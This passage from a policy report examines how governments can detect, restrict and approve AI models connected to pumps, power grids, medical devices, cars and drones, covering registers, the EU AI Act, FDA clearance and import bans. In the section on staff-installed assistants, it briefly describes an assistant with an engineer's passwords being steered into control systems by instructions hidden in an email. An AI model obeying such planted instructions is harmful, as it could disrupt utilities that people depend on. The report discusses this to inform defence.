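Since the connections that matter most are private, a government has to get information from the people who made them or from companies that serve them. AISI compares four sources of information about agents:

| Source | When a new use shows up | High-stakes uses it can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tool directories | Early | Only those with public tools | Hard to tell who the users are |
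| News, job adverts and company websites | Early | Only those announced in public | Often short on detail |
| Interviews and surveys of regulated companies | Months or a year later | Private ones too, if answers are compulsory | Takes a lot of staff time |
| Usage data from model and agent providers | Once people use it | Some, but probably not the highest-stakes ones | Needs access to private data |

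Only the compulsory survey is likely to find a private connection in a pumping station, and it is slow. AISI therefore suggests using the public sources first to decide whom to question. This suits payments, where the central bank already knows the main companies and can demand answers. It is less helpful for water, where there are so few public tools that a regulator would get no early warning and might as well question every utility.

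A register would make the survey permanent by requiring operators to declare certain connections before using them and to update the entry when something changed. The EU's AI Act, which the next section covers, takes a step in this direction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk AI systems must enter themselves and their systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into service. This also applies to providers who have assessed their system under the rules and concluded that it is not high-risk, so that officials can check those decisions. But a pump software provider's entry would not necessarily show which water companies had installed the software, or which pumps they had connected it to.

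Other proposals would register each agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a two-level scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, and standard registration would also record its function, the deployer responsible for it, how autonomous it is and which data it may use. Companies that chose the standard level would receive legal protections. For a regulator to know which agents can operate pumps, the entry would also need to list the equipment each agent can control.

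People may not sign up for a register, and Werbach's protections are meant to solve that problem. A water company has little reason to register if all it gets is paperwork and extra scrutiny. If registration reduced its liability after an accident, its lawyers would probably insist on registering. A fine for unregistered connections could have the same effect if the company thought it might be caught.

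Some operators could not fill in a registration form accurately even if they wanted to. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68 percent of organisations could not clearly distinguish their AI agents' actions from people's. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), almost all the practitioners agreed that a company needs an inventory of its agents before it can oversee them, and one described thousands of agents being created with no clear owner. A government register can only be as good as these inventories. A duty to register might at least force companies to make them, which would be of some use even if the regulator never looked at them.

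Entries would also go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined one MCP registry in August 2026, eleven months after the registry's earliest record, and found that 41 percent of servers had published more than one version. A new version might only fix a spelling mistake, or it might turn a tool that reads the pump's speed into one that sets it. Requiring a new declaration for every update would overwhelm the regulator with paperwork. It would be more practical to require one only when the agent gains a new power, such as control of another pump.

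### Incident reports and inspections

A government can also require operators to report accidents. These reports would reveal some connections that operators had failed to register, and would show which kinds of connection lead to accidents. But they are filed only after the damage is done, and they would not reveal an agent that had run the pumps for five years without an accident. A company that had connected its agent illegally would also be admitting to an offence by reporting an accident.

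Even an honest company can report an incident involving an agent only if it knows the agent was involved. If a tank overflowed at night, the engineers might blame a faulty sensor, especially if they were among the 68 percent who could not tell an agent's actions from a colleague's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that operators log each agent's actions, intermediate outputs and relevant context under a separate identity for that agent, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened (a later section covers such identity schemes). Many MCP implementations log little, so a duty to report incidents would need to come with a duty to keep logs.

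An inspector could find a connection that the company had not registered or reported. At the pumping station, the inspector could trace the commands for pump 3 back to the computer that sent them, see what software was running there, and find out from the night staff who set the speeds. This would work even if the computer had no internet connection and the model's weights had come from an unknown website.

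Inspection takes staff and time, so it suits water companies and grid operators, which are few in number and whose locations regulators already know. It would not work for the exposed Ollama hosts, more than half of which are on telecom networks that include home connections. Few people would accept police visits to thousands of homes to check what hobbyists had connected to their chatbots. Inspectors also see a plant only on the day they visit, and a company that knew they were coming could unplug the computer first. Surprise visits and logs that staff cannot easily alter would make it riskier for a company to hide a connection this way.

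A register backed by occasional inspections could give a regulator a fairly complete picture of the AI connections at law-abiding utilities. It would not show what a criminal group had built. The bank or utility that the group targets has a better chance than the regulator of noticing something, because the commands eventually have to reach its own systems.

### The cost to privacy

The more useful a log is to an investigator, the more private information it is likely to contain. A water company's log may hold little beyond tank readings, but the full context of an agent's work at a hospital or a bank would include details about patients or customers. An organisation that runs its own model to keep such data on site would lose that benefit if it had to send every log to a regulator. Anyone who broke into the regulator's systems could also steal the logs of every organisation that had sent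 them.

A list of which utilities had connected which models to which equipment would also be valuable to an attacker. Researchers who study exposed systems already guard against this. Xu and colleagues published only aggregate figures, not individual addresses, and *Same Name, Different Server* replaces server names with codes so that nobody can use the data as a list of targets. A public register of pump controllers would remove that protection, so the sensitive entries would have to be confidential.

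A regulator could reduce both risks by collecting less data. To warn the water company about a dangerous flaw, the regulator needs to know which model the company runs, that the model can operate pump 3, and whom to call at night. The tank readings and the model's outputs can stay in the company's logs unless an accident or inspection gives the regulator a reason to ask for them.

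## Which connections do AI laws forbid or restrict?

A regulator that finds an AI model running a water company's pumps can order the company to disconnect it only if a law restricts the connection. Export controls and chip rules mostly restrict who can get or run a model, but a government can instead regulate what people use it for. Under such rules, anyone may download Qwen3.8-27B and have it draft letters, but a company that lets it control pumps takes on legal duties, and a few uses are illegal for everyone.

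This approach suits critical tools because much of the danger comes from the tool, whichever model the company chose. But it requires a government that can find and punish the operator, which is easy with a water company and hard with an anonymous website. The EU's AI Act targets both kinds of operator. It sets detailed rules for critical infrastructure, though most of these rules don't apply yet, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

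### When a pump controller is high-risk

The AI Act forbids some uses of AI in Article 5 and attaches extra duties to others, which it calls high-risk. Under Article 6(2), these include the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. DATUREX's *Recital 55* reproduces the lawmakers' reason, that a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life.

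So a pump controller is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The EU clarified that term in July with an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if people use it only for things like efficiency, automation or convenience, and that use is unrelated to safety. Article 6(1b) overrides this if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

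The water company tells its model to save electricity and to keep the hill tank at least half full. The first instruction is plainly about efficiency, but the second may be a safety function if firefighters or a hospital depend on that water. Suppose a float switch starts the pumps whenever the tank runs low. A model failure would then only waste some electricity, and the company could argue that its system is not high-risk. Without the switch, a failure could cut off the hospital's water, and that argument would not hold. This gives companies a good reason to install float switches, but a regulator can't classify the software without knowing how the plant is equipped.

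How a model is connected can also affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. A system might qualify if the model drafts a pump schedule and an engineer decides whether to use it, but it probably won't if the model sets the pump speeds directly. A supplier that relies on this exemption has to write down its reasons before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may give companies more help with borderline cases. It had draft guidelines on classification when the amendment came out, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026).

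### What the supplier and the water company must do

Suppose the controller is high-risk and the water company buys it from a software firm. Under the Act, the firm is then the provider and the water company is the deployer, and the firm has to do most of the work of complying.

| Who | Main duties | Articles | What this could mean for the pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | 9 | Test what happens when a sensor reports the wrong tank level |
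| Software firm | Make the system record events automatically | 12 | Log every change of pump speed |
| Software firm | Let people oversee and interrupt the system | 14 | Give the night staff a way to stop it |
| Software firm | Make it accurate, robust and secure | 15 | Keep strangers from sending it false readings |
| Software firm | Assess compliance and register the system | 43, 49 | Complete the paperwork before the first sale |
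| Water company | Follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the system | 26 | Train the night staff to override it |
| Water company | Monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it becomes dangerous | 26 | Take back manual control and tell the firm and the regulator |

For critical infrastructure, Article 43 lets the firm assess its own system without an outside inspector. A careless firm could declare a poor controller compliant, and the regulator might find out only after an accident. Article 49 has providers register these systems at national level rather than in the EU-wide database, which makes it easier to keep the list away from attackers.

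Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. They have two days if the system has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and normally up to 15 days for other incidents.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. A company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the July amendment extended this to slightly larger companies. A water company with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, or up to €3 million if it qualifies for the lower limit. But many European water suppliers are public bodies, and the Act lets each country decide to what extent they can be fined.

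### Who is responsible for an adapted open model

A water company that builds its own controller from a downloaded model takes on the software firm's duties as well as its own. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", according to Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act. Under Article 25(1), the company also takes on those duties if it repurposes a ready-made general-purpose assistant to run high-risk equipment.

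The firm that supplied the assistant then stops being the legal provider of that system. It normally has to give the water company documentation, a list of known failures and enough technical access to test the system. But under the amended Article 25(2), it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, like Meta's ban on using Llama 2 to operate critical infrastructure. The water company would then have to show, without the supplier's help, that the system is accurate and robust. That would probably persuade many small utilities to buy a finished product from somebody else.

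The Act exempts a lot of open-source software, but Article 2(12) withdraws the exemption when somebody puts the software into service as a high-risk system or for a banned use. So the water company can't avoid its duties by choosing a free model. Suppliers get more protection. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools, so a programmer who publishes a free MCP server for pump controllers doesn't have to sign an agreement with every utility that uses it. That exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, but Alibaba seems unlikely to negotiate a written agreement with every company that downloads Qwen and builds a high-risk system on it.

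Developers of open models also have fewer duties for the models themselves. According to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, they must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and not monetise the model, to qualify. Models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, don't qualify. A company that modifies a general-purpose model may become its provider, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. A water company that fine-tuned Qwen on a few years of tank readings would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would be responsible for the pump controller but not for Qwen.

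The AI Act exempts people from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Someone who connects a model to their heating pump at home therefore has no duties as a deployer.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The water company could connect its model now without meeting any of the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including water supply. They moved it to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, whose approval is covered in the next section. They said that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

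Other parts of the Act already apply. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). New rules that took effect the same day require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI. Neither change would protect a water tank from an AI system connected to its controls.

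The delay may matter for longer than 16 months because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a firm that lawfully sells one pump controller in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

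A private company that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to connect its model before December 2027. It might not keep the exemption for long, because companies often update AI software. But the amendment does not specify whether replacing an old model with a newer one is a significant change, and the company would argue that it isn't.

### Could the EU recall published weights?

Besides issuing fines, national authorities can use Article 79 to order the company responsible for a dangerous system that breaches the Act to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further distribution. Article 3(16) defines recall as getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the company doesn't obey in time, the authority can ban the system. Article 82 also lets authorities act against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

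Shutting down a pump controller is fairly simple. The authority orders the water company to switch it off, and the night staff set the pump speeds by hand. If the controller came from a software firm, the authority can also make the firm warn its other customers.

The July amendment put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses to comply. But the amendment left critical infrastructure to national authorities. If Google built a pump controller on its own Gemini model, the water company's national regulator would still supervise it.

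The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. For a hosted model, a recall would look much like the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, at least for European customers.

A developer that has published a model's weights could comply with a withdrawal by removing its own download page, but it cannot carry out a recall. The Act doesn't explain what the developer would have to do instead, since its definition of recall covers AI systems and does not mention models. The developer might have to warn the users it knows about and ask them to delete their copies. Alibaba could not even withdraw its permission to use Qwen3.8-27B, because the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable.

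The authorities would be more effective if they ordered operators to stop using the dangerous model, one system at a time. That could work well, at least for water companies that had registered their systems.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU recently began testing whether a government can forbid a use of AI when the underlying models are public. Nudification apps turn ordinary photos of people into realistic nude or sexual images. The July amendment added them to the uses banned under Article 5, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and a violation can cost up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

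The lawmakers had to define the ban so that it didn't outlaw every image generator. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such images without the person's consent. It also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make such images without the person's consent.

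The rules leave some room for open models, because a developer's duty to respond to misuse depends on how it released the model. Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as if it were a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies.

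On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began, people in Germany and Italy could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. At least two of them sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which suggests they were using an open-weight model. The only large site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

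Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This doesn't prove that the sites were breaking the law, which protects only identifiable people, but their main precaution appeared to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. Regulators would also struggle to prove a violation, because they can hardly upload photos of real people as a test. Mantzarlis suggests letting them test with photos that volunteers have donated, or giving them full access to how the sites process images.

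One day is too soon to judge a ban, and some of the authorities responsible for enforcing it were barely ready. Germany had given the job to its network regulator, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. Ireland's enforcement office, which matters because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there, was five months old. Austria had not named an authority, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026). The Commission's detailed guidelines on banned uses date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out.

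The Commission's first reported step was to send Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of these apps. Pressing large companies may achieve more than looking for the people behind each website. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on ordinary companies such as Google and Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, and that the platform behind one of the sites advertised on Meta. Those companies have offices in the EU and would lose far more from a fine than a website with an unknown owner would.

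A ban on nudification websites is harder to enforce than a ban on unlicensed pump controllers would be, because a website can serve millions of people from a country that ignores European law, while a water company can't move its pumps abroad. The websites are easier to detect, though, because anybody can visit one and see what it does, whereas a regulator has to enter the pumping station to find the controller.

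### Chinese rules on AI use

China also regulates generative AI, but its main regulation probably wouldn't apply to a Chinese water company that used a downloaded model to run its own pumps. That regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI, has applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. It requires providers to control what their models produce and, if a service could influence public opinion, to pass a security assessment. Companies that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public are exempt.

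Older cybersecurity rules are more relevant. Under regulations from 2021, Chinese authorities designate important networks in sectors such as energy, water, transport and finance as critical information infrastructure. Their operators must undergo a security review if they buy a network product or service that could affect national security. In May 2023, after such a review, the Chinese internet regulator told these operators to stop buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. It could presumably also stop them from buying a foreign AI company's services, but the rules are less suited to model weights that an engineer downloads for free.

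### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments have mostly relied on promises about their own behaviour to restrict AI's connection to weapons, the most dangerous tools.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress used the annual defence act to make it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons.

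These commitments are more credible than their wording suggests, because no president wants to lose control of the arsenal to a computer. But a court could not easily enforce either one. The act states a policy but sets no penalty, and the agreement with China has no inspections, since neither country would let the other examine its command system. The agreement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A military could keep a person in charge of the launch while an AI system analysed the radar data and reported that missiles were coming. A president with ten minutes to respond might have little choice but to trust the system.

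Governments have made less progress on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Talks among 128 countries at the UN in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International, describes the outcome more favourably, as a pledge to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the final text left open whether the rules would be binding.

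Even binding rules would constrain only the countries that accepted them, and some of the largest arms producers oppose them. A treaty might still persuade other countries and their militaries not to buy such weapons, but it would do little to stop an armed group from connecting an open-weight model to a drone.

### Does the law act too late?

Laws on AI use work best against organisations that stay in one place and have something to lose. A water company, for example, has premises and a licence, and its insurer might refuse to pay for a flood caused by an illegal controller. An anonymous operator has none of these reasons to obey. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, but a fine has little effect if nobody can locate the operator.

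Critics also object that the law acts too late. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of fake sexual images of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that about one in six female members appeared in such images or were associated with them. They argue that the EU's existing rules acted only after the harm was done, relied on victims to find and report the images, and placed the strictest duties on large platforms when most of the material was on small sites, many of them offshore. The law could also act too late with pumps, since a fine would not refill the hill tank or help patients in a hospital that had lost its water.

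This is a fair criticism of rules that depend on complaints, but a law on use can also apply before anything goes wrong. The AI Act will require the supplier, before the first sale, to test the pump controller and provide a way to stop it. A company that skips these steps will break the law even if the tank never runs dry. Shultz and colleagues still support regulating use, and want the EU to enforce the nudification ban fully, extend it to the misuse of open-weight models, and impose duties on the companies that host websites, register their domain names and process their payments.

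That would hinder a website that needs customers. A criminal group that attacks a water network with its own copy of a model does not advertise or take card payments, so there are fewer companies a government could press to stop it. But the group still has to gain access to the pumps, and a government can legally require the water company to block unauthorized access.

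## Can safety approval keep AI out of power grids, vehicles and medical devices?

Governments already require permission to sell or operate many dangerous machines. For example, a company that wants to sell an insulin pump in the United States first needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can refuse a pump controlled by an AI model, whether the model is hosted or downloaded, American or Chinese. The company has to describe its product to get clearance, so the FDA doesn't have to search for the connection.

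Safety approval works fairly well for medical devices and nuclear plants. It is weaker for the rest of the power grid, where companies mostly approve their own software, and weaker still for water systems. It hardly applies to home-built drones.

### What utilities should do and what they must do

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries, advises utilities on connecting AI to the computers that run physical processes such as pumping. The agencies sort a plant's systems into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. They expect predictive models, which might spot a failing generator, at the lower levels. Language models typically belong on the office networks,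 working on data sent from the plant.

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They tell utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also suggest asking first whether an older technology would work.

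The water company's pump agent goes against much of this advice. It sets pump speeds overnight with nobody watching, and it manages a tank that a hospital may depend on. To follow the advice, the company could have the plant send tank readings to the office, where the model, with no connection back to the pumps, would draft a schedule for an engineer to approve.

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring advice, but American grid operators also have binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards, and once the federal energy regulator approves them, a company that breaks them risks a fine of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

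These standards cover changes to important control systems, whether or not the change involves AI. A transmission company that wants to install a model in a major control centre has to restrict which computers can reach the control system, and check beforehand whether the new software could weaken the system's security. Somebody at the company then has to authorise and record the change, and auditors can ask for the records later.

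The person who approves the connection works for the company that wants it. The standards make a careless or secret connection risky, but they don't give the government a chance to refuse a well-documented one. They are also much lighter for smaller facilities and mostly leave out the local lines that bring power to homes.

Nuclear plants have stricter rules. An American plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it must get the commission's approval before making a change that would more than minimally increase the risk of certain accidents. A plant would almost certainly need that approval to let a language model control its cooling pumps, and the commission could refuse.

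Water companies have far fewer duties. Under a 2018 law, American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have done so, but they don't have to send in the assessment. In March 2023, the EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, water industry groups joined them, and the EPA withdrew the requirement in October.

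The 2018 law doesn't cover most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems because they are too small. A town with two part-time operators has nobody who can judge an AI supplier's test results. Larger systems struggle with basic security too. In 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had recently inspected were violating the law's requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

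Small utilities may also be the most eager to connect an agent, since they can't afford night staff. They would probably buy one from a supplier instead of building it. CISA tells utilities to demand that suppliers explain the AI in their products and let customers turn it off, but a small utility has little bargaining power with a multinational. A rule for suppliers would help small utilities more than this advice does.

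### Assistants that staff connect themselves

A company can approve or refuse only the connections it knows about. An engineer might install a general AI assistant on an office computer without telling anyone, to summarise emails and fill in maintenance forms. If that computer can also log in to the system that controls the pumps, the assistant may be able to reach them even though nobody decided to connect it.

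In December 2015, hackers got into the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, stole staff passwords and used them to reach the control systems. They cut off power to about 225,000 customers. An AI assistant with an engineer's passwords could reach the control systems the same way, either by mistake or because somebody had hidden instructions in an email it was summarising.

It is unclear how often utility staff set up such connections. The Gartner survey on employees' use of prohibited AI tools was not specific to utilities, and many of those employees were probably pasting text into a chatbot. That can leak secrets, as when engineers in Samsung's chip business put confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023, but it doesn't let the AI operate a machine.

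AI can also arrive through a supplier. CISA notes that some control devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. A later update could add more AI features. A grid company would have to record that it had installed the update, but it couldn't tell from the version number that a feature used AI, so it might approve one without realising it.

The most reliable defence is to set up a plant so that it can only send data outwards, which means no AI assistant in the office can change a pump's speed. This doesn't depend on knowing what staff or suppliers have installed. But engineers can't adjust the pumps from home either, which a small utility may need them to do.

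### How the FDA approves AI in medical devices

An American company that wants to sell medical software must first determine whether the software counts as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the legal definition of a device excludes software for hospital administration, patient records and general wellness, as well as some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasons for the advice.

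If the software is a medical device, the type of FDA review depends on its risk. Most AI devices are classed as moderate-risk, so the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route, while a high-risk device needs full approval based on clinical evidence. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

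It was hard to tell whether any FDA-authorised device used a language model. On 10 June, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. But the FDA had cleared UpDoc's diabetes app the previous December. UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June and described the app as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. In 2025, the FDA had promised to explore ways of tagging devices that use language models on its public list.

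UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the maximum dose and the rules for changing it, and the patient reports blood sugar readings by talking or typing. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator by comparing it with an older insulin program, without a clinical study.

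The FDA has therefore allowed a language model to support a dangerous decision but not to make it. The model could still cause harm by passing on the wrong blood sugar reading, a risk that the consultancy Innolitics raises in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). A water regulator could ask for a similar design, in which the model talks to the night staff and a fixed program sets the pump speeds.

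### What happens when the software changes

An AI device may change often after the FDA clears it. Normally, a company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety. Since 2022, the law has also let companies agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for some changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe each change, how the company will test it and what effect it could have. UpDoc's plan lets it add newly approved insulins or a Spanish version without asking the FDA again, but every change has to preserve the fixed dosing logic.

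The plan doesn't include replacing the language model, so UpDoc would have to judge whether a new model could significantly affect safety and, if so, apply for another clearance. If UpDoc relies on a hosted model, it might not control the timing, because the host can update or retire the model. An open-weight model is easier to regulate in this respect because the company can keep a copy exactly as the FDA saw it.

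In August, the FDA asked for ideas on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which doesn't change any policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one suggestion, a confidential file in which model developers would give the FDA technical details and promise to announce updates. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would move the agency from preventing dangerous connections towards detecting and undoing them. The FDA's paper had drawn more than 500 comments by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

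The FDA is already letting selected companies offer digital health devices to certain Medicare patients before getting authorisation, according to its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The companies must collect data on how the devices perform, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. It plans to select up to about 40 companies and excludes devices that could pose a serious risk.

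Two of the first four companies in the FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health devices use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, is developing a voice agent to give cognitive behavioural therapy to patients with significant depression or anxiety. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices are effective. Lawyers writing in FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) doubt that the agency clearly has the power to exempt some devices while still requiring authorisation for similar ones.

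Patients can also connect software to their own devices. For about a decade, some people with diabetes have used free programs that read a glucose sensor and adjust an insulin pump automatically. These programs use ordinary formulas, but a patient could connect an AI model too. In 2019, the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after one user had an insulin overdose. The agency can act against a company that sells such a system, but it has little control over what patients do at home. In 2023, it cleared a version of one of these programs, years after some patients had started using them.

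### The ban on Chinese and Russian software in cars

The closest precedent for keeping a whole class of software out of a machine is a US Commerce Department rule on connected cars, which communicate by radio with phone networks or other devices. The rule, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, bans certain software and hardware from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. It covers automated driving software and the systems that connect the car to the outside world.

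Commerce issued the rule under the emergency powers law behind most American sanctions, so it did not have to prove that any particular program was unsafe. It decided that the whole class posed an unacceptable risk to national security. Unlike Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the rule went through public comment and gave companies time to prepare. It took effect on 17 March 2025, but the software ban starts with model year 2027, whose cars first went on sale in 2026. BIS, which enforces the rule, says the hardware ban starts with model year 2030.

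A carmaker with foreign suppliers has to file a declaration at least 60 days before it imports or sells the cars, confirming that it has investigated its supply chain and that nothing in the cars breaks the rule. If it later finds a significant error, BIS expects a corrected declaration within 60 days, and this duty lasts for ten years. A software update alone doesn't require a new declaration, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, so BIS may learn little about software installed after the sale.

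The connected vehicle rule has large exemptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Import Ban on Connected Vehicles with Chinese or Russian Components* notes that it leaves out heavy trucks and buses, for which BIS planned a separate rule. The definition of connectivity systems also excludes sensors such as cameras and lidar, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. BIS has since issued three general authorisations for particular kinds of import, and a company can apply for its own.

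Two other exemptions matter more for AI models. The rule exempts open-source software if anyone can read and reuse all of its source code, but it is doubtful whether Qwen's weights would count as source code. The rule also exempts software written before 17 March 2026, unless a Chinese or Russian company alters it later. An American carmaker that had downloaded an older Chinese model and maintained its own copy might therefore be able to keep using it.

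Chinese-controlled carmakers face a broader ban. Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports, sales of connected vehicles and systems* explains that they may not sell connected cars with the covered systems in the United States, even if the software comes from elsewhere. They also may not run driverless taxi services there.

A government could copy this approach for water by making suppliers of pump software declare which models their products contain. The approach works for cars because a fairly small number of manufacturers each sell thousands of identical vehicles and would lose a lot if BIS caught them lying. Large suppliers of industrial software are in a similar position. But a declaration would not cover a controller the water company built itself, and a ban based on nationality would not stop an American model from running the pumps badly.

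### Permission to drive

The car rule addresses national security and doesn't test whether an AI system drives well. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if it finds a defect. European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale.

Some American states require a permit for driverless cars. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. A regulator can therefore remove AI from a fleet quickly when one company operates every car.

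Safety regulators have much less power over software that car owners install themselves. In 2016, the US road safety agency asked a start-up called comma.ai for evidence that its planned kit, which added automated steering and braking to ordinary cars, was safe. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product and about a month later published the software for free, so anyone could download and adapt it. The company now sells a device that can run it.

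### Drones and robots that people build

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of airliners in great detail, but not the design of ordinary small drones. Owners have to register drones that weigh 250 grams or more, and most of these must broadcast their identity in flight. Hobbyists can build their own and add a broadcasting module. These rules help the police find the owner but don't require anyone to approve the software that controls where the drone flies.

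Import controls have the same weakness. In December 2025, the US communications regulator stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, though it later made some exceptions. This will affect what shops can sell, but people can keep flying the drones they already own and connect them to any AI model.

Home robots need even less permission. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve products before they go on sale, though it can seek a recall if they hurt people. Hugging Face helps publish free plans for a small robot arm that people can make with a 3D printer, and a recall would have no effect if there were no manufacturer to carry it out.

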